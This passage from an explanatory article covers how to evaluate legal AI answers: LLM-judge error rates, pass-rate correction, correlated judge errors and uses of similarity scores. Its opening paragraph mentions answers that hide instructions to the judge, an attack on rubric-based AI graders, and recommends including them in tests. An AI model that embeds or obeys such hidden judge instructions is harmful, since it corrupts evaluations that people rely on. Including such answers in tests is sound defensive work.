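Nagl suggests further test answers. An empty answer or a copy of the facts should score near zero. Padding and invented authorities should not raise a score, and a defensible alternative should keep its credit. The test should also include answers with hidden instructions to the judge, which succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders in research Nagl cites.

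An evaluation should report results separately for each kind of error. A check that catches every wrong deadline but no swapped parties would catch half of the errors in a test split evenly between the two, and the average would hide that it misses every duty placed on the wrong person.

### How many errors remain?

The two rejection rates don't show how many of the accepted answers are wrong, because that also depends on how many were wrong to begin with. Take an invented set of 1,000 answers, of which 200 are legally invalid. A check flags 70% of the invalid answers and 10% of the valid ones:

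| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Valid answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 flagged answers, 64% are invalid. Of the 780 that pass, 60 (7.7%) are invalid. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers had been invalid, the same check would have flagged 112, and a lawyer reviewing those would have found only 14 (12.5%) invalid.

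The overall pass rate can conceal these errors. It is 78% in the first example, close to the true 80%, because the 60 invalid answers that passed nearly offset the 80 valid ones that failed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with the same two error rates as an example. If only half of the answers were valid, it would still pass 60%. They correct the pass rate $\hat p$ with

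$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.78+0.70-1}{0.70+0.90-1}=0.80$$

where $q_0$ is the share of invalid answers the judge rejects, $q_1$ is the share of valid answers it accepts, and $\hat\theta$ is the estimated share of valid answers. People have to grade a sample to measure $q_0$ and $q_1$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can greatly amplify bias if the judge is weak and its error rates on the sample differ from those on the real answers. The correction also improves only the estimate for the whole set, without showing which 60 answers are wrong.

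#### What does a second check add?

Suppose a second check has the same error rates, and an answer must now pass both. If the errors are independent, the second check finds 70% of the 60 invalid answers that the first one missed. If both checks make exactly the same errors, it finds none. The third row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, separately among the valid and the invalid answers:

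| Checks | Invalid answers that pass | All answers that pass | Share invalid | Valid answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 60 | 780 | 7.7% | 80 |
| Two, independent errors | 18 | 666 | 2.7% | 152 |
| Two, correlated errors | 34 | 710 | 4.8% | 124 |
| Two, identical errors | 60 | 780 | 7.7% | 80 |

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes to which $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ are equivalent is

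$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Models from different developers are somewhat less alike. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed each individual judge.

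Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another language-model judge. Looking up section 92 in the official text will show that it doesn't exist, even if every judge believes it does, but a lookup won't reveal that a real provision was misapplied. Ghafouri combined the language-model judges with a program that applied fixed rules to the full patient record, and together they found 97% of the planted errors. The program had an advantage because Ghafouri had also used a rule-based checker to select the correct runs.

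### What are similarity scores still good for?

#### Finding the relevant source

Embedding scores can help find passages related to a question among thousands of provisions or judgments, and a lawyer or another check can then decide whether those passages apply. Mujahid and colleagues, for example, use embeddings to find the source sentences closest to each claim, then test the claim against those sentences with a separate measure.

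*What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool that searches about 4,000 UK judgments for sentences similar to a judge's draft. The closest passages weren't always the most useful, because results with a cosine of at least 0.85 often repeated the draft almost word for word and offered no real legal analogy. A judge who saw several such results might think that many courts had independently reached the same view, when they had all quoted the same passage.

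#### Spotting copies and off-topic answers

High similarity scores are still useful for detecting copying. An unusually high overlap can show that a model has repeated the judgment it was supposed to review, as happened in AppellateGen.

A very low score can reveal an answer to the wrong question. In LexFlip, unrelated sentences scored between 0.19 and 0.39 on the seven embedding metrics, while identical sentences scored 1. But a correct answer may also score low if it argues from different law or rightly says that the documents don't settle the question, so a low score is a reason for a person to review the answer, not to reject it automatically. Baral recommends using these metrics to choose which simplified clauses a person should review, but not to certify that a clause is safe to publish.

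#### Cheap ranking in templated tasks

Overlap scores take almost no compute, and they can rank answers reasonably well when the form is fixed, as in the German exam solutions. A developer with hundreds of such solutions could use these scores to drop the weakest versions of a model before paying lawyers to grade the rest. Manrique and colleagues call BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE "supporting signals" and rely on other measures for legal quality.

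Such a ranking can still underrate a model with a different style, as it did Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the short German questions. Lawyers should therefore grade a few answers from every model before a developer drops any model.
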